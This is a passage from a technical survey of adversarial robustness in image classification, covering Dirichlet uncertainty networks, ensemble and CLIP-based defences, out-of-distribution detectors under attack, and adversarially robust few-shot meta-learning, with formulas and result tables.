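The parameters (10, 1, 1) represent a confident prediction of the first class. The parameters (1, 1, 1) make every list of probabilities equally plausible, which is the right output for an image unlike anything in the training data. The parameters (10, 10, 10) give the same average prediction as (1, 1, 1), but with strong evidence that the image is ambiguous. Differential entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads. It can be negative, and it is highest for (1, 1, 1).

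Evidential networks learn these parameters from ordinary labelled images. Their loss is the expected squared error, or a similar measure, between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty that pulls unsupported evidence towards zero.

Prior networks, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced in 2018, also train on unfamiliar images. The loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the network's distribution with a target distribution. The target's parameters are typically 10 for the correct class and 1 for the others on a familiar image, and 1 for every class on an unfamiliar one. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the result can change if the two are swapped.

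Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, argue that the original order was unsuitable and reverse it. For example, images that look alike may carry the first label half the time and the second label the other half, giving targets of (10, 1, 1) and (1, 10, 1). The reversed loss is lowest at their average, (5.5, 5.5, 1), which correctly indicates an ambiguous image with plenty of evidence. The original loss is lowest for a wide distribution that covers both targets, with an α₀ of about 1.6, which is less than the 3 of an image with no evidence.

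With this better control, Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to give adversarial examples the correct class but higher uncertainty than ordinary images. They claim this makes the network more robust and allows it to detect attacks.

A Dirichlet distribution alone may not reveal an attack. If an attacker changes the output from (10, 1, 1) to (1, 10, 1), the predicted class changes, but the total evidence and the differential entropy stay the same.

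### Dirichlet uncertainty under attack

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested four Dirichlet-based networks on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The networks were EvNet, an evidential network; PriorNet, a reverse-KL prior network; PostNet, which estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input; and DDNet, which learns to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. The researchers limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and ran PGD against the predicted class only.

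They then ranked inputs by differential entropy and tested whether the ranking separated correct predictions from wrong ones and clean images from attacked ones. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which resembles the AUC, except that random guessing scores the share of examples in the group being detected. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Correct or wrong, no attack | Correct or wrong, length 1.0 | Attacked or clean, length 0.2 | Attacked or clean, length 1.0 | Attacked or clean, length 4.0 |
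|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7% | 1.2% | 66.9% | 32.9% | 31.2% |
| PriorNet | 92.9% | 24.9% | 56.0% | 49.2% | 35.4% |
| DDNet | 97.6% | 0.8% | 60.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| EvNet | 97.9% | 4.0% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.5% |

The drop in the second column exaggerates how badly the uncertainty estimates fail, because a random ranking would score the share of predictions that are correct, and PGD drives that share towards zero. The last three columns are easier to interpret because half the images are attacked, so a random ranking scores 50%. The worst possible ranking, with every clean image judged more uncertain than every attacked one, scores 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%. PostNet and DDNet come close to that at length 4.0, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. Both detected FGSM better than PGD, so single-step attacks again made uncertainty look more useful than it was.

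Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty itself, making familiar images look unfamiliar and the reverse, and both attacks worked on all four networks.

Kopetzki and colleagues' PriorNet does not directly test Malinin and Gales's claim about detecting attacks, because its standard training used unfamiliar images but no adversarial examples. When the group added adversarial examples to the training of all four networks, the predicted class became more robust, but none of the networks became better at detecting attacks.

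They tried three remedies: training on PGD examples that attack the class, on PGD examples that attack the uncertainty, and on images with random noise. To avoid depending on another gradient attack, they evaluated each remedy with randomised smoothing. This method takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input and calculates a distance within which, with high statistical confidence, no perturbation can change the outcome. The table shows how many images the smoothed detector correctly identified as familiar (CIFAR-10) or unfamiliar (SVHN) with this guarantee, at the lowest noise level.

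| Training | PriorNet, familiar | PriorNet, unfamiliar | PostNet, familiar | PostNet, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2% | 3.7% | 23.6% | 99.3% |
| PGD against the class | 99.8% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 99.4% |
| PGD against the uncertainty | 1.1% | 99.2% | 30.3% | 94.9% |
| Random noise | 1.5% | 97.5% | 63.3% | 93.4% |

PriorNet put nearly all the images on one side of its threshold, and training only changed which side. Adding noise gave PostNet a better balance, but the smoothed detector still mistook 35.7% of familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and these errors were guaranteed to persist under any small perturbation. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that training improved results on one group of images but worsened them on the other.

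### Combining layers and resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside a single network by combining predictions from its layers. They had noticed that when an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, simple classifiers attached to earlier layers usually still classify it as a dog. They also replaced the input with a stack of four copies at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

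An ordinary average lets one overconfident layer outvote the rest, so they devised an alternative called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's raw class scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median or another fixed rank, such as the third highest.

Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). The averages are 1.3 and 3.3, so "car" wins. After step 1 the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0), and step 2 changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The medians are 0 and −2, so "dog" wins.

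A combination of three such networks, without adversarial training, reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. The best models on the public leaderboard at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four percentage points.

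Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the wrong class, which they took as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, traced much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking. To test this, they altered the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images. The random changes to the input made the loss surface jagged, and CrossMax hid the useful gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended the layer that decides a class's score to change as the attacker tries to raise that score, but this switching also makes the gradient a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example.

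Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a copy of the model that averaged the layers, then tested the attacked images on the real defence. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 test images per dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
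| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These results are for a model trained with the released code, because the larger ensemble behind the 72% figure was not public. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under his own adaptive attack, which is still less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

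Fort had also found a serious error in the first version of the re-evaluation, which had reported an accuracy near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the budget to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

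Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the budget shouldn't count as failures of the model, because they change what people see too. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations looked like anything recognisable.

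### Rejecting images when different models disagree

Networks trained on the same images for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a different kind of model may be more useful for checking a classifier's answers. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) pairs a classifier with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to score how well a text matches a picture. The system, Multi-Shield, gives CLIP a short description of each class, such as "Picture of a dog", and accepts the classifier's answer only if CLIP ranks the same class highest. Otherwise it rejects the image.

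They ran AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 under two assumptions about the attacker. The unaware attacker targets only the classifier. The adaptive attacker knows the parameters of both models, the class descriptions and the rejection rule, and has to make both models agree on a wrong class. They counted a rejected attack as a success when computing robust accuracy, but a rejected clean image as an error when computing clean accuracy.

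| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy, without and with Multi-Shield | Attacked, no Multi-Shield | Multi-Shield, unaware attacker | Multi-Shield, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8%, 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7%, 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 75.1%, 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
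| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 97.9%, 97.2% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 61.2% |
| STL-10, vision transformer | 97.8%, 97.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 17.2% |

The 91.8% in the top row consists entirely of rejections. The system did not classify any of those images, so an attacker who only wants to stop it from working needs no knowledge of CLIP.

Multi-Shield raised the accuracy of the five robust CIFAR-10 classifiers against the adaptive attacker by 1.3 to 5.5 points, but lowered their clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy against the attacker by 4.5 to 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 to 8.0. Two older rejection methods did worse on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One fell from 96.1% to 0% once the attacker took it into account.

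The gains were much larger for some classifiers without adversarial training, though this may be partly because an attack on two models at once is hard to optimise. On all four datasets where Villani and colleagues compared architectures, the vision transformer gained the least. This may be because CLIP's image encoder was also a vision transformer in the configurations they describe, and similar architectures may be easier to fool together. CLIP had no adversarial training, and an attack on it alone reduced its accuracy to 0%. Villani and colleagues plan to train it adversarially as well.

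## 2019–2025: Detectors of unfamiliar images under attack

Most of the attacks so far changed images of classes the classifier knows. A detector of unfamiliar images should reject images of anything else before anyone acts on the classifier's label, but an attacker can target the detector too.

### Two ways to fool a detector

The detector gives each image x a score S(x), which should be high if the image resembles the training data. It accepts the image if S(x) is at least a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. Designers often set τ so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. The AUC, which doesn't depend on τ, measures how often a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

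Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, define the attacker's two options:

make an unfamiliar image pass: maximise S(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

make a familiar image fail: minimise S(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If a detector accepts an unfamiliar image, the system acts on a meaningless label. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a mailbox that a traffic-sign classifier labels as a speed limit of 70. A detector can also reject familiar images that the system could have classified correctly.

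Getting a detector to accept an unfamiliar image should be easier than ordinary evasion. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a dog must overcome what the network has learned about dogs, whereas an image that shows no known class has no correct label to overcome, and the attacker can succeed with any known class. If the image need not show anything in particular, the attacker can also start wherever the network is weakest, including regions of input space that the training data never constrained.

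Very small changes to an image can be enough to fool a detector. In Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUC of 84.3%. Changing each pixel value in the CIFAR-100 photographs by at most 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit of 8/255, lowered the AUC to 13.0%.

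### Why confidence grows far from the training data

One might expect a network to become less sure as its input moves away from anything it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the most common kind of network does the opposite. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. The proof follows an input x as it is multiplied by a growing factor α:

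1. The network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within one region, the raw class scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where V and a are constant.
2. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, αx must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Provided that no two rows of V are identical, one class has the highest rate for almost every x. Its lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1.

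Suppose two classes have the scores 0.5α + 1 and 0.3α + 3 in the last region. They tie at α = 10, but at α = 50 the scores are 26 and 18, and the first class gets a probability of 99.97%. Some detectors divide all scores by a constant to make the network less confident, but a larger α then produces the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training images, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those images. They concluded that the ReLU architecture is responsible for ReLU networks' high confidence there.

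The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values cannot exceed 1 and so α cannot grow without limit. To test whether the effect still appears, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range, and networks trained on four datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

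### Training for low confidence in a neighbourhood

Since adjusting the outputs afterwards could not solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), is adversarial training applied to noise. Let c(u) be the network's confidence on an image u. ACET minimises

average over training images of L(f(x), y) + λ · average over noise images z of [ max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of ln c(u) ]

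The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability throughout the neighbourhood of z. Hein and colleagues made the noise images by drawing random pixels or scrambling those of training images, then blurring the result. They used a budget of 0.3 and searched for the maximum with 40 steps of PGD. For comparison, they also trained a network with the noise images but without the inner maximum. The table gives the AUC for separating clean CIFAR-10 test images from other images.

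| Compared with CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Noise only | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise, attacked | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images attacked to change their class | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

A network trained on noise alone rejected noise but not slightly altered noise. ACET fixed this, even against 200 steps of PGD, with a classification error no higher than that of ordinary training (8.44% compared with 8.87%). The attacked noise had the same form and budget as in training. ACET did not help the network recognise CIFAR-100 photographs as unfamiliar, which look much more like CIFAR-10 than noise does. The experiment did not include attacks on these photographs.

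Chen and colleagues trained on real photographs instead of noise. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, already did this by teaching the network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated photographs, but without an attacker in the training. Their own method, ATOM, adds an extra class, K + 1, for unfamiliar images, and trains the network to put such images there even after an attack:

average over training images of L(f(x), y) + λ · average over unfamiliar images z of [ max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(u), K + 1) ]

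The detector rejects an image if the network gives the extra class a high enough probability. Most photographs in a large collection are easy to reject, and training on them improves the network little, so ATOM selects the hard ones. Before each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 photographs and sorts them by the probability of the extra class, lowest first. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. The skipped photographs presumably include some that show the known classes, and the network should not learn to reject those.

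The table shows false acceptance rates for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. For the corruption attack, Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each image, using corruptions such as blur and noise, and kept the one that the detector scored as most familiar.

| Method | No attack | Corruption | Gradient attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 50.54% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
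| Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% | 96.88% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

Outlier Exposure was nearly as good as ATOM when images were not attacked, but useless under the gradient attack. In ATOM, adding the attack to training lowered the false acceptance rate under the gradient attack by 79.35 percentage points, and choosing hard photographs instead of random ones lowered it by 23.76. ATOM worked less well on CIFAR-100, where it accepted 32.30% of unattacked unfamiliar images and 93.15% of corrupted ones.

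### Certified limits on confidence

PGD may miss the true maximum, so neither ACET nor ATOM can guarantee that a detector will reject every altered version of an image. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), replaces PGD's search with interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take while the image varies within the budget.

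Suppose a unit computes 2a − b from two pixels with values a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the budget lets each pixel change by up to 0.01. The unit's largest possible result is 2 × 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.63, and its smallest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.57. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, and so on to the output. The calculated ranges include every possible value, but they can also include impossible ones because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both compute 2a − b, their difference is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.06 to 0.06.

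At the output, let D_kl be the resulting upper limit on the score of class k minus the score of class l. Then no image within the budget can have a confidence above

max over k of 1 / Σₗ exp(−D_kl)

With ten classes, if no two logits can differ by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. One GOOD network's confidence was provably below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee.

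GOOD trains the network to keep these differences small around unfamiliar images. With N familiar images xᵢ and M unfamiliar images zⱼ, and writing D(z) for the largest of all the D_kl around z, it minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (κ/M) Σⱼ ln( ½ D(zⱼ)² + 1 )

At first D can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, and the logarithm stops it from dominating. Once D is small, the second term is close to ½D², which keeps pushing the differences towards zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues also raise ε and κ gradually, because training can fail otherwise.

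The unfamiliar training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after CIFAR-10 itself was removed. Forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowers confidence on familiar images. A variant, GOOD80, therefore applies the full ε only to the 80% of unfamiliar images with the lowest worst-case loss, and sets ε = 0 for the rest. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with ε = 0.01. Every method except ordinary training used images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

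| Training | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 (all images) | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee lowers clean AUC by almost seven points for GOOD80 and more than twenty for GOOD100, compared with Outlier Exposure. The guaranteed figures are also poor. GOOD80 is provably better than Outlier Exposure in the worst case, but its guaranteed AUC of 42.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing. ACET did far better under the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, but a stronger attack might reduce its score.

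GOOD works much better when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones. A network trained on SVHN house numbers had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs at ε = 0.03, and still classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly. On MNIST, GOOD100 separated digits from handwritten letters with an AUC of 99.0% without training on letters, but its guaranteed AUC at ε = 0.3 was only 3.3%.

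GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as the ordinary network. A network certified with interval bounds against changes to familiar images had reached 71.2% with a smaller budget of 2/255. But GOOD's guarantees don't cover familiar images, and an attacker may still change their predicted class or make the detector reject them.

The AUC measured under attack may be too high. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network can be flat around an unfamiliar image because every unit in some layer outputs zero, so the gradient vanishes. They ran attacks from several starting points and added attacks transferred from other models, but warned that the results might still overstate robustness. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) tried to avoid the loss in clean detection by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate certified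 network that only distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. It claims almost no loss in either classification or clean detection, and claims to remedy the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had proved.

### Attacking both groups of images

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier tests had been too weak. The original tests of OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier, had attacked the classifier but not the detector. ALOE, which trains adversarially on both familiar and unfamiliar images, had been tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 1/255. Other tests had perturbed only the unfamiliar images.

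That last omission makes a large difference. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.5, and an attack can move either score by 0.3. The familiar image still scores higher if the attack only lowers its score to 0.6 or only raises the unfamiliar image's score to 0.8, but doing both reverses the order.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used PGD to attack the detection score directly, with a budget of 8/255, on familiar images, unfamiliar images and both. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing. Their main examples were ALOE and OSAD, not ACET, ATOM or GOOD. But the tests of those three had also left out attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, and GOOD was tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget about a third as large.

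Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, ATD, trains a network to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using features from an adversarially trained classifier. The network learns from attacked familiar images, attacked photographs of other things, and artificial features from a generator trained to make them look familiar. They did not attack the generator's output, which is already designed to fool the detector. They claim a large improvement over all earlier methods under the same attack, but ALOE had also looked robust when only its designers had tested it.

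In a two-dimensional example, they found a conflict that may affect any such defence. Attacking familiar points during training enlarged the accepted region around them, while attacking unfamiliar points shrank it. Making a network more robust to attacks on one group may therefore make it less robust to attacks on the other, as when Kopetzki and colleagues' training moved nearly all of PriorNet's errors from one group of images to the other. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) adds that these defences depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the designer collects, and that adversarial training on those images may make the network less accurate on familiar ones.

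### Bayesian detectors

Bayesian networks had a good reputation for detecting unfamiliar images, and Feng and colleagues had found no earlier study that attacked them as detectors. The researchers measured average selective accuracy as in their other tests, but half the images were now unfamiliar, and each unfamiliar image that the detector accepted counted as an error. The attack changed only the unfamiliar images, with the same budgets as before, and lowered the networks' uncertainty about them.

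| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 83.92% | 61.02% | 47.16% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 83.88% | 55.22% | 20.01% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Variational, function space | 84.10% | 60.00% | 15.45% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Dropout | 77.51% | 75.31% | 15.31% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Variational, weights | 79.16% | 72.97% | 15.33% |
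| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Variational, function space | 80.54% | 78.15% | 15.24% |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods fell to about 15.3%, the lowest possible score, so under PGD the networks assigned higher confidence to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they had trained on. FGSM lowered the best method's score by only about two points. HMC again resisted better than the rest, but its score of 47.16% was slightly worse than random rejection. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar set and MNIST as the unfamiliar one, HMC's score fell from 77.57% to 45.14%.

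*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tested both directions on a small variational network trained on MNIST. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in various typefaces. Before the attack, entropy was mostly low for digits and high for letters. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly removed this difference. Such a perturbation would change each pixel by less than 0.02 if it were spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

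It was easier to raise the network's uncertainty about digits than to lower its uncertainty about letters. To raise entropy, an attacker only has to move a digit towards the boundary between two classes, but to lower it, the attacker has to move a letter well inside the region of some digit. Users of such a detector may therefore have more to fear from an attacker who wants it to reject everything than from one who wants to disguise unfamiliar images. The difference in difficulty does not contradict the argument that unfamiliar images are easy to disguise, because that argument compares disguising them with ordinary evasion.

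### Smoothing the score

Some detectors alter the image before they score it. ODIN changes each image slightly to raise the network's confidence, and PRO does so to lower it. The hope is that the change will affect familiar and unfamiliar images differently. Stoica and colleagues found that each method resists attacks that push confidence in one direction but remains vulnerable to attacks that push it in the other. This is to be expected, since PRO partly undoes an attack that raised the confidence but adds to one that lowered it.

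Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise instead, which favours neither direction. It scores many noisy copies of the image with an existing detector and takes the median, m. It also computes the median absolute deviation, σ, which measures how much the scores vary. On the assumption that familiar images give steadier scores, it rewards steadiness, but only if m is above a level t that 95% of familiar images exceed:

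S = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/σ)

With t = 0.7, λ = 0.01 and m = 0.9, an image whose noisy copies vary by σ = 0.01 scores 1.1, and one whose copies vary by σ = 0.1 scores 0.92. Steadiness alone is a weak signal, with an average AUC of 70.45% for a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unattacked unfamiliar images, compared with 83.73% for the median alone.

Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS improves on earlier methods by up to 40 AUC points under attack. More noise made the detector more robust but less accurate on clean images. They argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it computes its score without gradients. That would not stop an attacker who knows the method and applies expectation over transformation to the underlying score.

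## 2018–2025: Meta-learning robust classifiers from a few examples

A detector of unfamiliar images rejects classes it does not know. A few-shot classifier instead learns them from a handful of labelled images, too few for ordinary adversarial training. From 2018, researchers therefore turned to meta-learning and had models practise on many small tasks under attack. (Practising on many kinds of attack, so that a model copes with a new one, is a separate line of work.)

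### Ordinary few-shot classifiers under attack

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, attacked three undefended few-shot learners. All three extract image features with a network that stays fixed for each new task, then fit a simple classifier to the features of the support images. ProtoNet averages the features of each class and assigns a query image to the nearest average. R2-D2 fits a ridge regression, and MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, which maximises the margin between classes.

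The tasks came from Mini-ImageNet, which has 600 photographs in each of 100 classes, and CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100. Test classes never appear in training. With five support images per class, clean accuracy was 70% to 78% on Mini-ImageNet and 80% to 84% on CIFAR-FS. PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced all of these accuracies to 0.00%.

Ordinary classifiers trained on large datasets are hardly more robust. Adversarial retraining can help them, but it fails with only 25 images. When Goldblum and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary MAML model on the support images, its robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while its clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. A few gradient steps evidently cannot make fragile features robust. MetaOptNet's wide margin did not help either, presumably because a small change in pixels can move an image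 far in feature space.

Robustness therefore has to come from meta-training, where attacked images can be included in the support set, the query set or both. An attacker can also target either set or both in the finished system. Altering a query image causes one error, while altering support images can make every later prediction wrong.

### ADML: crossing clean and attacked images

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, attacked both sets. Their algorithm, ADML, uses FGSM to make an attacked copy of each task's support and query images. With one inner step, it works like this:

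1. Adapt to the attacked support images: θ′_adv = θ − α ∇L(θ; attacked support)
2. From the same start, adapt to the clean ones: θ′_clean = θ − α ∇L(θ; clean support)
3. Test the first model on clean query images: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′_adv; clean query)
4. Test the second on attacked query images: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′_clean; attacked query)

A model adapted to one kind of image must therefore also work on the other. For comparison, Yin and colleagues also trained MAML on a mixture of clean and attacked images. On Mini-ImageNet with five clean support images per class, FGSM lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 36.7% for standard MAML and from 57.1% to 41.7% for MAML trained on the mixture, but only from 59.4% to 57.0% for ADML. They set the attack budget to 2 without giving units. If they meant 2/255, this is a quarter of the usual 8/255.

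Their other results give a reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, ADML's accuracy was 69.9% on clean images, 65.7% under an attack with a budget of 2 and 59.2% under one with a budget of 0.2. The smaller attack lowered accuracy more, but every perturbation within 0.2 is also within 2, so the true robust accuracy at 2 can be no higher than about 59%. ADML trained on FGSM images with a budget of 2 and had probably overfitted to that particular step, as Mądry and colleagues had seen in other networks trained on FGSM.

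Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and attacked it using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 18.49%. These tasks have five classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 20% under any attack.

### Adversarial Querying: attacking only the query images

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Querying, leaves the support images clean. If A(θ, S) stands for the parameters after adaptation to a support set S, the aim is to

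minimise over θ the average, over support sets S and query images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_A(θ,S)(x + δ), y) ]

For each task, training proceeds as follows:

1. Adapt the model to the clean support set.
2. Run PGD on the query images against the adapted model.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked query images, and pass its gradient back through the adaptation to update θ.

Attacking the query images trains the model directly for robust accuracy on new tasks, whereas attacking only the support set would train it for clean accuracy after robust fine-tuning. The method works with any learner whose adaptation step has a usable gradient. It increased training time by a factor of 1.4 for ProtoNet, 2.7 for R2-D2 and 4.7 for MetaOptNet.

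The main alternative was robust transfer learning. Goldblum and colleagues trained the same feature network by standard adversarial training on all the training classes at once, then fitted the same simple classifier to each new task. The table shows accuracy before and after a PGD attack, with five support images per class.

| Dataset and learner | Ordinary meta-learning | Robust transfer learning | Adversarial Querying |
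|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, ProtoNet | 70.23% → 0.00% | 31.14% → 22.31% | 52.04% → 27.99% |
| Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 | 73.02% → 0.00% | 39.13% → 25.33% | 57.87% → 31.52% |
| Mini-ImageNet, MetaOptNet | 78.12% → 0.00% | 50.23% → 22.45% | 60.71% → 28.08% |
| CIFAR-FS, ProtoNet | 79.66% → 0.00% | 45.98% → 35.63% | 63.53% → 40.11% |
| CIFAR-FS, R2-D2 | 82.81% → 0.00% | 53.26% → 33.33% | 69.25% → 44.80% |
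| CIFAR-FS, MetaOptNet | 84.11% → 0.00% | 60.72% → 35.11% | 71.07% → 43.79% |

Adversarial Querying beat transfer learning in every comparison, before and after the attack, but its clean accuracy was 13 to 18 points lower than that of ordinary meta-learning. With one support image per class, its robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was between 17.69% and 20.59%, no better than always predicting the same class. On CIFAR-FS it was 26% to 32%.

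Goldblum and colleagues also tried other attacks on R2-D2. On Mini-ImageNet, PGD with 20 random starts left 30.31% accuracy, and a momentum attack left 31.87%. On CIFAR-FS, images transferred from another robust network left 59.68%, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected. PGD with 20 starts left 46.57% on CIFAR-FS, more than the 44.80% left by a single start. Extra starts cannot raise accuracy on the same model and images, so the results must vary between runs by more than the reported standard error of 0.13 points.

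### How much of the network should adapt

MAML, which changes every layer during adaptation, did worst. With Adversarial Querying, it reached a clean accuracy of 33.45% and a robust accuracy of 23.07% on Mini-ImageNet. When Goldblum and colleagues let it change only the last layer, these rose to 40.06% and 25.15%. Earlier research on transfer learning had found that robustness depends on the early layers and that retraining them destroys much of that robustness. Fine-tuning them on a few clean images probably has the same effect.

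The best robust learners therefore adapt very little, and their robustness also depends on which part adapts. With R2-D2's feature network, MetaOptNet reached 24.68% robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, while R2-D2 reached 31.52%.

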